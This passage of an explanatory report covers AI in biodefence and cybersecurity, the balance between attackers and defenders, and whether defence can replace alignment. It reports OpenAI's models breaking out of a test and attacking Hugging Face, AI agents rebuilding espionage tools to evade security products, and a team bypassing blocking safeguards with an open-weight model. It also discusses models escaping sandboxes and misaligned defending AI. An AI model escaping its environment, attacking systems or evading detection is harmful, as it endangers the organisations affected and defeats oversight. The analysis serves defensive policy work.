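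Gronvall points out that screening every order would still leave other routes open, because scientists can alter an organism's DNA without ordering a new sequence. She considers screening necessary but one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

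## AI for spotting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments

Once a new disease is spreading, the harm depends on how soon somebody notices it and how quickly people get protection. Health officials have to detect the outbreak, identify its cause and, if they suspect an attack, trace the source. Scientists and companies then have to design a medical countermeasure (a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test), test it, manufacture it and distribute it. AI can greatly shorten some of these steps but hardly affects others.

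### What two weeks are worth

If infections double every three days, they double about 4.7 times in two weeks:

2^(14/3) ≈ 25

Responding two weeks earlier therefore means starting with about 25 times fewer infections, for example 400 instead of 10,000. Contact tracers might be able to follow up 400 cases, but probably not 10,000. If the early response doesn't slow the disease, the outbreak will still reach 10,000 infections two weeks later.

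Early warning of an outbreak does little good unless someone is ready to act on it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) mentions that HealthMap, which uses language-processing software to search for reports of unusual infections, picked up early COVID-19 cases in China as a "cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown etiology". *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), compares how the United States and South Korea then responded. Both countries had the same testing technology, and both detected their first case on 20 January 2020. South Korea quickly authorised private laboratories to test people, and its government reported about 20,000 tests a day by mid-February. Until late February, American regulators did not let hospital and university laboratories use their own tests without emergency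 authorisation, and the only authorised test was giving invalid results because of contamination.

### Reading all the genetic material in sewage

Most disease monitoring starts with patients. For instance, hospitals report an unusual number of people with a cough and fever, but this method works only once many people are ill. COVID-19 reached the United States during flu season, so doctors mistook many of the first cases for flu.

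Infected people also shed genetic material from the pathogen into the sewers, whether or not they see a doctor. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that the coronavirus showed up in wastewater four to seven days before a surge in clinical cases. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak that much earlier means catching it when there are 2.5 to 5 times fewer infections.

Most American wastewater programmes use PCR, which tests for particular pathogens. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) describes targeted methods of this kind as the fastest and most sensitive, but a laboratory has to decide in advance what to look for. Metagenomic sequencing does not require this choice. Staff take a sample at a treatment plant, remove some of the bacterial and human material, and put the rest through a machine that reads short fragments of genetic code.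 Software then compares the fragments with databases of known organisms. *Testing wastewater for public health*, a handbook from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends running both kinds of test side by side.

The main technical difficulty is that a new virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage. If one fragment in a billion comes from the virus, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find one on average, and has a 37 per cent chance of finding none. The laboratory can pay to read more fragments or wait until more people are infected. If infections double every three days, waiting for four times as many infected people delays detection by six days.

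The largest American effort of this kind appears to be CASPER, a coalition of academic, government and private laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents data from 1,206 samples that CASPER collected at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. SecureBio (2026), one of the partners, reports that CASPER detected a single case of measles in a sewer system serving more than a million people. By March 2026, CASPER had detected measles 21 times.

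This is remarkable sensitivity, but SecureBio does not yet know how many measles cases CASPER missed. To find out, it would have to compare its results with recorded cases in every area it monitors. The method may also do worse with other diseases. Adalja and colleagues warn that the sensitivity of wastewater testing is uncertain for pathogens that people shed irregularly or in small amounts. The Brown University Pandemic Center lists how wastewater readings relate to the number of infected people as an unresolved question.

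Sequencing can also show that an alarming result is harmless. In November 2025, CASPER found mumps downstream of an international airport. The sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so it probably came from a recently vaccinated traveller. A PCR test that detected mumps without identifying the strain could have led health officials to look for an outbreak.

Besides city sewage, nasal swabs and waste from aircraft toilets are useful for spotting outbreaks. SecureBio has collected more than 16,000 swabs in Boston. It has also studied aircraft waste with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo. Human viruses make up a much larger share of the genetic material in that waste than in city sewage.

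### Coverage, cost and speed

The CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025, according to Adalja and colleagues. This paid for testing at airports and about 1,500 sampling sites that covered 45 per cent of the population. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say the CDC's wastewater system covered 47 per cent at first and covers 42 per cent now. These figures are a poor measure of protection against a new pathogen, because most of the sites use PCR, which looks for known genetic sequences.

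A programme in Houston does metagenomic testing for as little as $500 a sample. At two samples a week, one sewer system would cost:

$500 × 2 × 52 = $52,000 a year

If other cities could match that price, the country could cover 1,000 sewer systems for $52 million. That is a seventh of the CDC's former budget for this work. The budget fell to $155 million for 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. Covering the 1,000 systems would take about three-quarters of the requested amount.

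CASPER's results also have to arrive sooner. The fastest warning it had given by March 2026 took seven days from the collection of a sample to a call to local health officials. SecureBio has since received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation to cut the time from sample to result from 14 days to three. With a three-day doubling time, saving 11 days would mean about 13 times fewer infections. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from faster transport of samples, automated laboratory work and better use of computers, and little of it from new research. (SecureBio also evaluates OpenAI's models for biological risk. It says a separate team does this and that the grant puts no limits on what the team can publish.)

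Even a result that takes only three days can go unused. Adalja and colleagues found that some programmes have no connection to the local officials who would have to contain an outbreak. Some cities do not routinely receive screening results from their own airports. They describe this as a problem of governance rather than technology.

Metagenomic sequencing also picks up human DNA and could reveal, for example, how common HIV is in a neighbourhood. The privacy risk is greater when a sample comes from a single building or prison instead of a whole city. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want laboratories to remove human sequences, and they want a legal ban on police, employers and insurers using the data unless legislators explicitly allow it. They see these protections as a practical necessity because communities that distrust the system may refuse to take part.

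### Recognising an unfamiliar or engineered organism

A database search finds only organisms that resemble something in the database. One way to engineer a virus is to modify an existing one, so software can look for genetic fragments that join part of a known virus to a sequence from elsewhere. SecureBio's detection team, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, ran such a search on 35 billion pairs of fragments from wastewater. The search produced 14 alerts. Staff could quickly dismiss 13, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV.

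SecureBio now aims to read 80 billion pairs a week. If alerts continued at the same rate, it would get:

14 × 80 ÷ 35 = 32 alerts a week

A small team could check that many, so the test is good evidence that false alarms are manageable. But one known sequence cannot show how many engineered viruses the search would miss. SecureBio plans to have its own staff and outside consultants look for such gaps.

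Another approach uses software that needs no database and looks for any fragment that makes up a growing share of the sample from week to week, as a spreading virus would. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports a first test on data from a single city. Many harmless bacteria also become more common with the seasons or the weather, so someone still has to identify the fragments the software flags. The method also needs several samples to establish a trend, which uses up some of the time gained by early detection.

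So far, AI has helped most with checking the alerts. SecureBio gives leading AI models each flagged sequence, notes from its other software, a tool for searching genetic databases, and written rules for judging what they find. The models deal with the clear cases and people look at the rest, which has cut the human workload by about 80 per cent. As with AI that reviews security alerts, there is no figure for how often the models dismiss something a person would have investigated.

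In future, AI might also predict what an unfamiliar organism can do, such as how severe a disease it causes, from its genes and the likely shapes of its proteins. The National Academies think this will take much larger training datasets. Adalja and colleagues say that people now look for engineered organisms in wastewater only on a very small scale, mostly with private money.

### Tracing an outbreak to its source

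Attribution means working out whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and who is responsible. It has been extremely slow. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, it took nearly 20 years to attribute a 1979 release of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk to an accident at a weapons plant. The FBI took seven years to name a suspect for the anthrax letters of 2001, and the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

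AI could help identify who engineered a genetic sequence, because laboratories leave traces in their work, such as the standard genetic parts they tend to use. A model trained on many laboratories' work could suggest which laboratory's work an unknown sequence most resembles. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to build a reference library of these traces and to turn FELIX, a US intelligence research programme on detecting genetic engineering, into a permanent service. They acknowledge that research on AI for attribution has not yet given the country an effective capability.

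A model can recognise only the laboratories in its library. Unless it can also return "none of these", it will identify an innocent laboratory as the source whenever the real one is missing from the library. A government considering retaliation would therefore need other evidence, such as intelligence or records of purchases.

Attribution is useful mainly because it can help officials judge whether to expect another attack, and because the prospect of being identified may deter some attackers. It does little for people who are already ill, and vaccine developers do not have to wait for it.

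### Designing vaccines, antibodies and drugs

Vaccine developers need to know the shape of the protein they want the immune system to recognise. In 2020, scientists published the structure of the coronavirus's spike protein six weeks after the release of the virus's genetic sequence. The National Academies say that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, could now produce one for a similar virus in hours.

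The actual time saved in 2020 would have been less than six weeks, because researchers had already spent years on MERS, a related coronavirus, and had found small changes that hold the spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Many developers, including Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech, reused those changes. AI is likely to save more time when a virus has no well-studied relative, since generative models can propose many ways to stabilise a protein without years of trial and error.

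Evidence from patients is limited, but it includes SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine made of tiny protein particles that researchers at the University of Washington designed using computational methods. It became the first computationally designed protein medicine to complete a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, and received emergency approval during the pandemic. This shows that a computer-designed protein can work as a vaccine. It is weaker evidence that computational design speeds up development, because the first mRNA vaccines reached the public well before SKYCovione.

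AI could save more time with antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to attach to a pathogen. During COVID-19, scientists had to find people who had been infected, take their blood and search their immune cells for useful antibodies. With AI, they may be able to design an antibody from the virus's genetic sequence before they have found a recovered patient. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 targets. Attaching to a target is an important early step, but the protein must also be safe, reach the right part of the body and change the course of the disease.

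Safeguards against misuse can delay this work. AlphaFold 3's developers had planned to block designs involving certain viral sequences, so a team of experts who wanted to use it for an mpox vaccine had to wait several weeks for access. In an emergency, a delay like that could cancel out most of the time AI saves on predicting a protein's shape.

### Why faster design does not remove trials

A new drug normally goes through three phases of testing in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 tests the dose and looks for early signs of benefit, and Phase 3 tests whether the drug works in a large group. Phase 3 can take years. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, and announced that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had received a dose on 9 September 2026. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative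 AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if all goes well. Even if AI designs a drug quickly, doctors still have to follow patients long enough to see whether their lungs get worse more slowly.

A pandemic vaccine could be tested faster than rentosertib, because lung scarring, which rentosertib treats, is a slow disease. Suppose a vaccine trial has 30,000 participants, half of whom receive a placebo, and 1 per cent of unprotected people catch the disease in two months. About 150 people in the placebo group would catch it, compared with 15 in the vaccinated group if the vaccine prevented 90 per cent of infections. That difference would clearly show that the vaccine works. If the disease were ten times rarer, the same trial would need about 20 months to record as many cases. The first COVID-19 vaccines received emergency authorisation within a year of the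 virus's emergence, partly because so many people were catching it.

Emergency rules can remove much of the waiting between stages. Regulators can examine data as they arrive, allow the next phase to start before the last one has finished, and let people use a product before it has full approval. Governments can pay companies to start production before anyone knows whether a vaccine works, and accept that some of the money will be wasted. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want major hospitals to keep trial teams ready and have contracts in place before an outbreak. These measures don't make the body respond to a vaccine faster or reveal a side effect that takes months to appear. A regulator who shortens the follow-up accepts more risk, which is easier to justify when the disease is killing many people.

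Stockpiles save the most time, but only for products that already exist, such as masks, general-purpose medicines and vaccines against known threats. To prepare for viruses that nobody has seen, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose developing prototype vaccines for families of viruses that could cause epidemics. If scientists have already tested a vaccine against one member of a family, they can adapt it to a new member, much as they reused the MERS research in 2020. AI could help to design these prototypes now, while there is time for ordinary trials.

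### Factories and delivery

Suppose that a country of 300 million people needs two doses per person, and that its factories and clinics can manage 3 million doses a day:

600 million ÷ 3 million = 200 days

Doubling that capacity would save 100 days, far more than would be saved by predicting a protein's shape in hours instead of weeks. AI can help plan production, but a country still needs factories, raw materials and trained staff. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, modelled on an arrangement that lets the US military use commercial aircraft. They also worry about relying on China for the ingredients of medicines.

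Better monitoring can help officials send scarce treatments to the right places. During COVID-19, some antibody treatments worked against only some variants of the virus. Adalja and colleagues report that officials used wastewater results to see which variants were most common and decide which antibodies to deploy.

### Masks, clean air and germicidal light

Some defences work even when nobody has identified the pathogen. A mask with a good filter stops particles that carry an airborne virus, whether the virus is natural, engineered or new to science. N95 masks must filter out at least 95 per cent of test particles, although a badly fitting mask lets unfiltered air in around the edges. Ventilation replaces contaminated air, filters clean it, and germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates airborne microbes.

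In a room where the air mixes well, the amount of virus in the air is roughly inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. Raising the supply from two roomfuls an hour to eight would cut the virus to about a quarter, the same reduction Buterin assumes for transmission in his calculation. Clean air helps less when two people are talking face to face, because one breathes in what the other has just breathed out.

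These measures also give other defences more time to work. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, there will be about 100,000 infections after 30 days. If masks and clean air lengthen the doubling time to six days, there will be 3,200. The measures are therefore valuable even if they don't stop the outbreak, because far fewer people will have been infected when a vaccine arrives after a month.

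AI has only a modest part in physical defences such as cleaner indoor air and masks. It can model how air moves through a building, suggest where to put filters and germicidal lamps, or adjust ventilation when a room fills up. People still have to make the equipment, install it in millions of buildings and persuade others to wear masks. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue more generally in *Biosecurity Strategy* that physical infrastructure improves more slowly than computing. But a country can begin this work before it knows which threat it will face, and cleaner indoor air also reduces colds and flu.

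### Four plans for biodefence

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) adds AI to the Commission's list of technology priorities. A month later, RAND published a plan for nine overlapping defences, by a team led by Steph Guerra. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND considered only events at least ten times as severe as COVID-19. The Belfer Center and the National Academies cover a wider range of threats, including natural epidemics.

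| | Main aim | What it would do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies, 2025 | Protect useful research while managing its risks | Monitor diseases, design countermeasures and improve DNA screening |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, July 2026 | Build the technology for defence | Invest in surveillance, countermeasures, attribution, watermarks, model testing and DNA screening |
| RAND, August 2026 | Stop a release from happening | Restrict risky tools and data, and look for signs of misuse |
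| Belfer Center, August 2026 | Make attacks less damaging, and so less attractive | Analyse monitoring data, trace engineered organisms and speed up countermeasures |

All four want better detection, but they differ on what is holding it back. The Commission mostly lists technologies to develop. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think the monitoring tools already exist and the urgent work is to fund them and decide who is in charge. They propose a trust fund to stop budgets from rising after each epidemic and then falling again, and want metagenomic sequencing at every American wastewater site within five years. CASPER's record supports them on wastewater, since transport, money and poor communication now delay warnings more than any lack of AI does. Their argument applies less well to attribution, where the technology is still immature.

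RAND and the Belfer Center both see preparedness as a deterrent, because an attacker gains less from striking a country that can recover quickly. This should deter states most. ScholarPeer reports that RAND found state programmes easier to deter but harder to disrupt, while ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but easier to disrupt, for instance by cutting off their access to information and materials. Faster vaccines would still reduce the harm from attackers who cannot be deterred.

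The plans also conflict over access to biological data and tools. Guerra told Axios that she wants tiers of access, with the riskiest data open only to legitimate scientists. The National Academies' mpox example shows what happens when such a system doesn't recognise legitimate scientists in time. A tiered system would need to approve vaccine researchers before an outbreak starts, just as hospitals would need to have their trial contracts ready. According to ScholarPeer, RAND's hardest measures would take more than four years to build, and several would work less well if the United States acted alone.

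## Whether defenders or attackers gain more

Tiered access to biological data is one way to give defenders a tool while keeping it from attackers. Anthropic tried something similar in computing when it restricted Mythos Preview, because an AI that can find a flaw for a program's maintainers can also find it for an attacker. Developers cannot easily separate the two abilities. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, compares this to medical training, where doctors cannot learn to treat poisoning without learning how poisons work.

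Even skill at writing exploits, which turn a flaw into a working attack, helps defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false reports partly to this skill, because a working exploit is good evidence that the flaw is real. If a developer trained the skill out of a model, maintainers would probably have to sort through more false reports.

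### What tips the balance in computing

Anyone can read open-source code, so attackers can use AI to search it for vulnerabilities as easily as its maintainers can. A company that keeps its source code private has an advantage, because outsiders can study only the finished program. In his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects this advantage to disappear as AI gets better at analysing finished programs. He thinks attackers will have more trouble with software that an AI writes for a single organisation, since they usually cannot get a copy.

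Defenders have to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argues that this matters more when the best AI is expensive to run. Suppose that a thorough search costs $10,000 per program and a hospital uses 300 programs. The hospital would have to spend $3 million to search them all, while an attacker could choose one and spend $10,000. But if 1,000 hospitals use the same programs and split the bill, each pays:

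300 × $10,000 ÷ 1,000 = $3,000

Attackers can spread their costs too, because a flaw in a common program lets them attack everyone who uses it. Some attackers don't pay for the AI. Anthropic's September threat report describes a criminal who stole a victim's AI access key and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks.

Repairs take longer than attacks, because maintainers have to test a patch and users have to install it, while an exploit has to work only once. But repairs last. After Mozilla fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, nobody could use them against an updated browser. If AI helps programmers remove flaws faster than they add new ones, attackers will eventually have fewer to exploit.

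This does not help much with the cars, cameras and industrial machines that nobody updates. For these, Schneier suggests AI that inspects incoming data and blocks attacks before they reach the old software. The AI would have to recognise each new attack, so it is a weaker defence than a patch.

### What tips the balance in biology

Once an attack has begun, defenders are at a much greater disadvantage in biology than in computing. A software company can send a fix to millions of users in seconds. A vaccine maker has to produce every dose, and someone has to deliver and inject it, while a contagious pathogen multiplies without further effort from whoever released it.

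Before an attack, defenders are better off in biology than in cybersecurity. A hacker can test an exploit on a copy of a program many times an hour. Someone developing a biological weapon needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and may attract attention while getting them. Schneier thinks that doctors and virus researchers rarely misuse their knowledge because their long training also teaches professional ethics. AI could let people skip that training, though the trial with 153 novices suggests that the models of mid-2025 were a poor substitute for laboratory experience.

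Secrecy also works differently in the two fields. Someone who finds a software flaw can publish it once most users have the patch. Nobody can patch the human immune system, so researchers who discover how to make a virus more dangerous might have to keep the details secret for decades. Biological defence therefore depends more on barriers that stop an attack from starting, such as DNA synthesis screening, and on measures that work against almost any airborne pathogen, such as cleaning the air.

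### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can try to favour defenders by giving a selected group of them a new model first. They use it to find and repair flaws before the developer releases it to everyone with safeguards against misuse. Defenders keep their advantage until attackers get past the safeguards or obtain a comparable model elsewhere.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to the partners in Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, calls this "differential access". On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. New flaws are usually kept secret for 90 days, so some that Anthropic reported in the first week could still have been secret and unrepaired when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic relied on Fable 5's safeguards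 to keep protecting the systems with those flaws.

Three days after the release, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5. Schneier (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that Anthropic shut off the model for everyone because it could not tell Americans from foreigners. Fable 5 later returned to general release. Schneier thinks such a ban can only delay the problem briefly, since other leading developers are at most a few months behind.

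The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose that attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders do. If a system's owner installs a patch within two months, the system is safe with four months to spare. If the same repair takes a year, attackers have six months to use the flaw. More generally, for a flaw that takes longer than the head start to find and repair:

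time exposed = time to find the flaw + time to repair it − head start

| System | Defenders find the flaw after | Repair takes | Attackers can use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 0 months | 2 months | 0 months |
| The same browser, with a flaw that is harder to find | 5 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Hospital equipment | 0 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Camera that nobody updates | 0 months | No repair | As long as the camera is in use |

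Most software updates reach users gradually. If half of the unpatched devices get a patch every two months, 125,000 of a million devices will still lack it after six months. Another two months would protect half of those, so a longer head start helps even if it does not protect every device.

The example assumes that defenders look for the right flaws and that the developer keeps the model secure. Someone who stole the model's weights could use it immediately, without its safeguards. A company that uses a head start to protect the rest of the world also has to protect its own weights.

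Six months is a very short time in biology. In the earlier example, making and administering the vaccine doses alone took 200 days. Early access to a biological model would be more useful for preparing vaccines against families of viruses in advance, but for that to work, attackers would have to lack a comparable model for years.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. On that trend, leading models would have reached its level around November 2026. This lead is a rough guide to how long the restrictions could keep that level of ability scarce.

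Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, was comparable to Mythos. Epoch AI traces much of this disagreement to the tests. Some used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others had become too easy to show differences between the best models. The version Anthropic gave its partners was clearly better at writing exploits.

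Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws published by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of credits for using the model, so more searching probably explains part of the increase. AISLE, one of the companies whose tools curl has used, says that small open-weight models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. This suggests that defenders without access to Mythos Preview could have found some of the same flaws, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. The restrictions probably held back exploit writing more than they held back the search for flaws.

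Tests of whole attacks are harder to interpret. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of them in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. But the journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger to a poorly protected business than to an AI company with dedicated security staff.

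### What attackers have done with AI

The attackers in Anthropic's September threat report did not need the company's strongest models. In the cyber cases, which run from December 2025 to August 2026, they used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, as one would expect if the restrictions and safeguards worked, but it can only count activity it detected.

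Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. State spies, criminals and a political activist each attacked several victims in campaigns that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. In most of these campaigns, AI agents did or coordinated much of the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Investigators can therefore no longer assume that a complicated attack comes from a state.

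AI also made the attackers faster. One criminal group took sign-in data for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Faster patching would do little against someone who signs in with a stolen credential. AI that investigates alerts within minutes might help more, but only if the victim's systems raise an alert.

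Security companies have long made spies' work harder by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the spies to build new ones. Anthropic found a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents checked whether security products had detected its tools and rebuilt the tools if they had. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic thinks this automated rebuilding shifts the burden back onto defenders, and says that capable attackers could "at least in theory" adapt faster than defenders can respond.

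Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so readers cannot tell from them how common such attacks are or how many others failed. Researchers would need to track the same measures for years to judge whether attackers or defenders are gaining more. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier recommends a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that tracks trends in security data on threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. Glasswing's counts of flaws cover vulnerabilities and Anthropic's cases cover threats, but neither measures whether the damage from attacks is rising or falling.

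People who want to improve security also use AI to break into systems. In the case Rao reported, the people who used Claude to get into OpenAI's product were taking part in a bug-hunting programme. Companies run these programmes to have outsiders find weaknesses before criminals do, so such a break-in can help the defender.

### Discoveries that threaten encryption

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not see an "immediate and widespread threat". According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks that day to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Eight technology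 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the faster upgrade (Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

The government has not named the affected methods. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns against confusing the secret discoveries with mathematical work that Anthropic published on 30 November. Outside experts found that work interesting but no threat to encryption in use. One cryptography developer infers from the NSA's guidance that the secret discovery may be a way to attack a widely used family of methods without a quantum computer. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the warning. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised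 businesses to upgrade quickly.

The AI companies gave defenders a head start by telling the government first, but a head start helps less with encryption than with an ordinary software flaw. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's view that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Suppose a spy records a message in 2026 that has to stay secret until 2036, and learns to read it in 2030. Its owner loses six years of secrecy even if they upgrade their encryption in 2027, because the upgrade protects only what they send afterwards. The data recorded from an AI company might include model weights that it sent between data centres.

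Upgrading too fast is also risky. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) finds the NSA's advice to switch quickly surprising because the new methods are relatively young, so experts have had less time to look for weaknesses. Soghoian worries that a hurried change could make important systems fail. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to use them. There is no public evidence that it did, but the question matters for any head start, because a government agency that receives early warnings may do both defensive and offensive work.

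### What CNAS and Schneier expect

In the CNAS report, Caleb Withers says he thinks AI had helped defenders more than attackers up to September 2025, mainly by letting them watch more systems and respond faster. He gives three reasons why this could change. The first is the cost of using the best AI to search everything a defender owns. The second is that AI could carry out an entire attack without people. Withers notes that cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because sophisticated attacks took months of planning and thousands of hours of work, a limit AI could remove. The third reason is that AI makes mistakes, and attackers can tolerate them better. A defender's AI that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network does the harm an attacker intended, whereas a criminal whose attack fails can try another victim.

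Schneier, by contrast, expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. In his May essay, he predicts a more dangerous period first, because finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing one, and many systems never get patches. Later, he expects AI to write much more secure software and to find most flaws before release.

The two writers agree about much of the transition. Withers calls the outcome "not predetermined" and wants more research into AI for defence, among other measures. Schneier has also become less confident. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that it was "unclear who will win". He also wrote there that AI was not advancing cryptography. The NSA's warning came six months later, which is a reason to be cautious about any long-range forecast in this field.

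Events have partly confirmed Withers's second reason. In Anthropic's cases, AI agents did most of an attack, though people still chose the targets. His argument about cost looks weaker, because Schneier reports that a company in Prague used a much smaller model with better supporting software to reproduce the few Mythos Preview results that outsiders could check. Cheap AI would let defenders search everything they own, but keeping one expensive model away from attackers would then be pointless.

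Schneier's long-run prediction depends on whether AI can write secure code and reliable patches, and on whether people install those patches. He listed the first two among five "unknowns" in April, when he thought AI-written software was generally full of flaws. Since then, companies have repaired their own software quickly, while open-source maintainers have fallen behind. Better AI could help write patches faster, but people might still not replace old devices such as cameras.

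### Open-weight models and people without access

All defenders lose their head start once an open-weight model matches the restricted one, and open-weight models are only several months behind. If the lag were eight months, a system that takes a year to repair would be exposed for four months, even if nobody got past the safeguards on the original model. Schneier thinks monitoring users for signs of misuse could gain defenders "a few months at best", since people who run open-weight models can avoid it. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company, he argued in *Foreign Policy* that attempts at control were futile and that policy should turn to defence (Schneier (2026), in *Essays*).

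That is too pessimistic about short delays. A few months is enough for a browser maker to protect most of its users and for an AI company to patch its own servers, but not for a hospital with old equipment. The time might be better spent disconnecting or replacing the systems that nobody can patch quickly, starting with those whose failure would be most dangerous.

Open-weight models also help defenders when safeguards on the strongest models block their requests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable. The safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The team instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to reconstruct about 17,600 events. Because the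 team ran the model on its own machines, the records, including stolen credentials, never left the company. If governments had banned open-weight models to protect defenders' head start, the team would have lost a tool it needed during an attack.

A developer could avoid such delays by vetting security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for biologists, but it has to decide whom to trust. Project Glasswing began with large technology companies, which already had some of the best security staff. Volunteer maintainers, small hospitals and organisations in other countries are harder to check and have fewer people who can use the model well. Many of them can benefit without access, because when a large company fixes a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. This doesn't help them with software that only they use, or with mistakes in how they have set up their own networks.

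## Whether the defending AI can be trusted, and whether defence can replace alignment

Hugging Face's security team had to trust the AI model that reconstructed the attack on the company, because a misleading answer could have led them to close the wrong gap. Most AI defences need some trust of this kind, which is the basis of an argument that defence cannot replace alignment. The argument combines points that Carlsmith and several people who replied to Shlegeris make separately:

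- Strong defence needs capable AI.
- That AI needs broad access to the systems it protects.
- A capable AI with broad access is dangerous if it is misaligned, or if an attacker takes control of it.
- Strong defence therefore depends partly on alignment, and cannot wholly replace it.

The argument does not apply to defences that need no AI, such as air filters and hardware security keys, because they work the same way whatever any AI is trying to do. Even if defence cannot replace alignment, it could still prevent a great deal of harm.

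### How capable the defending AI has to be

In a reply to the Redwood Research essay, one reader raised the familiar dilemma that an AI is either too weak to do the job or too capable to trust. The reader wanted Shlegeris to describe an AI in between, one that could identify suspicious actions but was safe to use throughout a company. Someone answered that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was already somewhat useful for this.

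Later evidence supports that answer for many jobs. Google's Facade cannot plan or write code, and small open-weight models can recognise some serious software flaws. Systems like these are useful without being able to take over a company.

Other jobs need a model about as capable as the threat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company uses its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it trains and tests AI. A weak model might miss flaws that the newest model could use to escape, so a company cannot always choose an older model that it understands better. Carlsmith has a related worry, that AI may be able to automate AI research long before it can do much for safety. Defenders would then have only much weaker tools to use against very capable systems.

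### How much access it needs

Access depends on the task more than on the model:

| Defensive task | Access the AI needs | Harm a hostile AI could do | How people can check its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching open-source code for flaws | A copy of public code | Leave out a flaw | They can test each report, but may not notice an omission |
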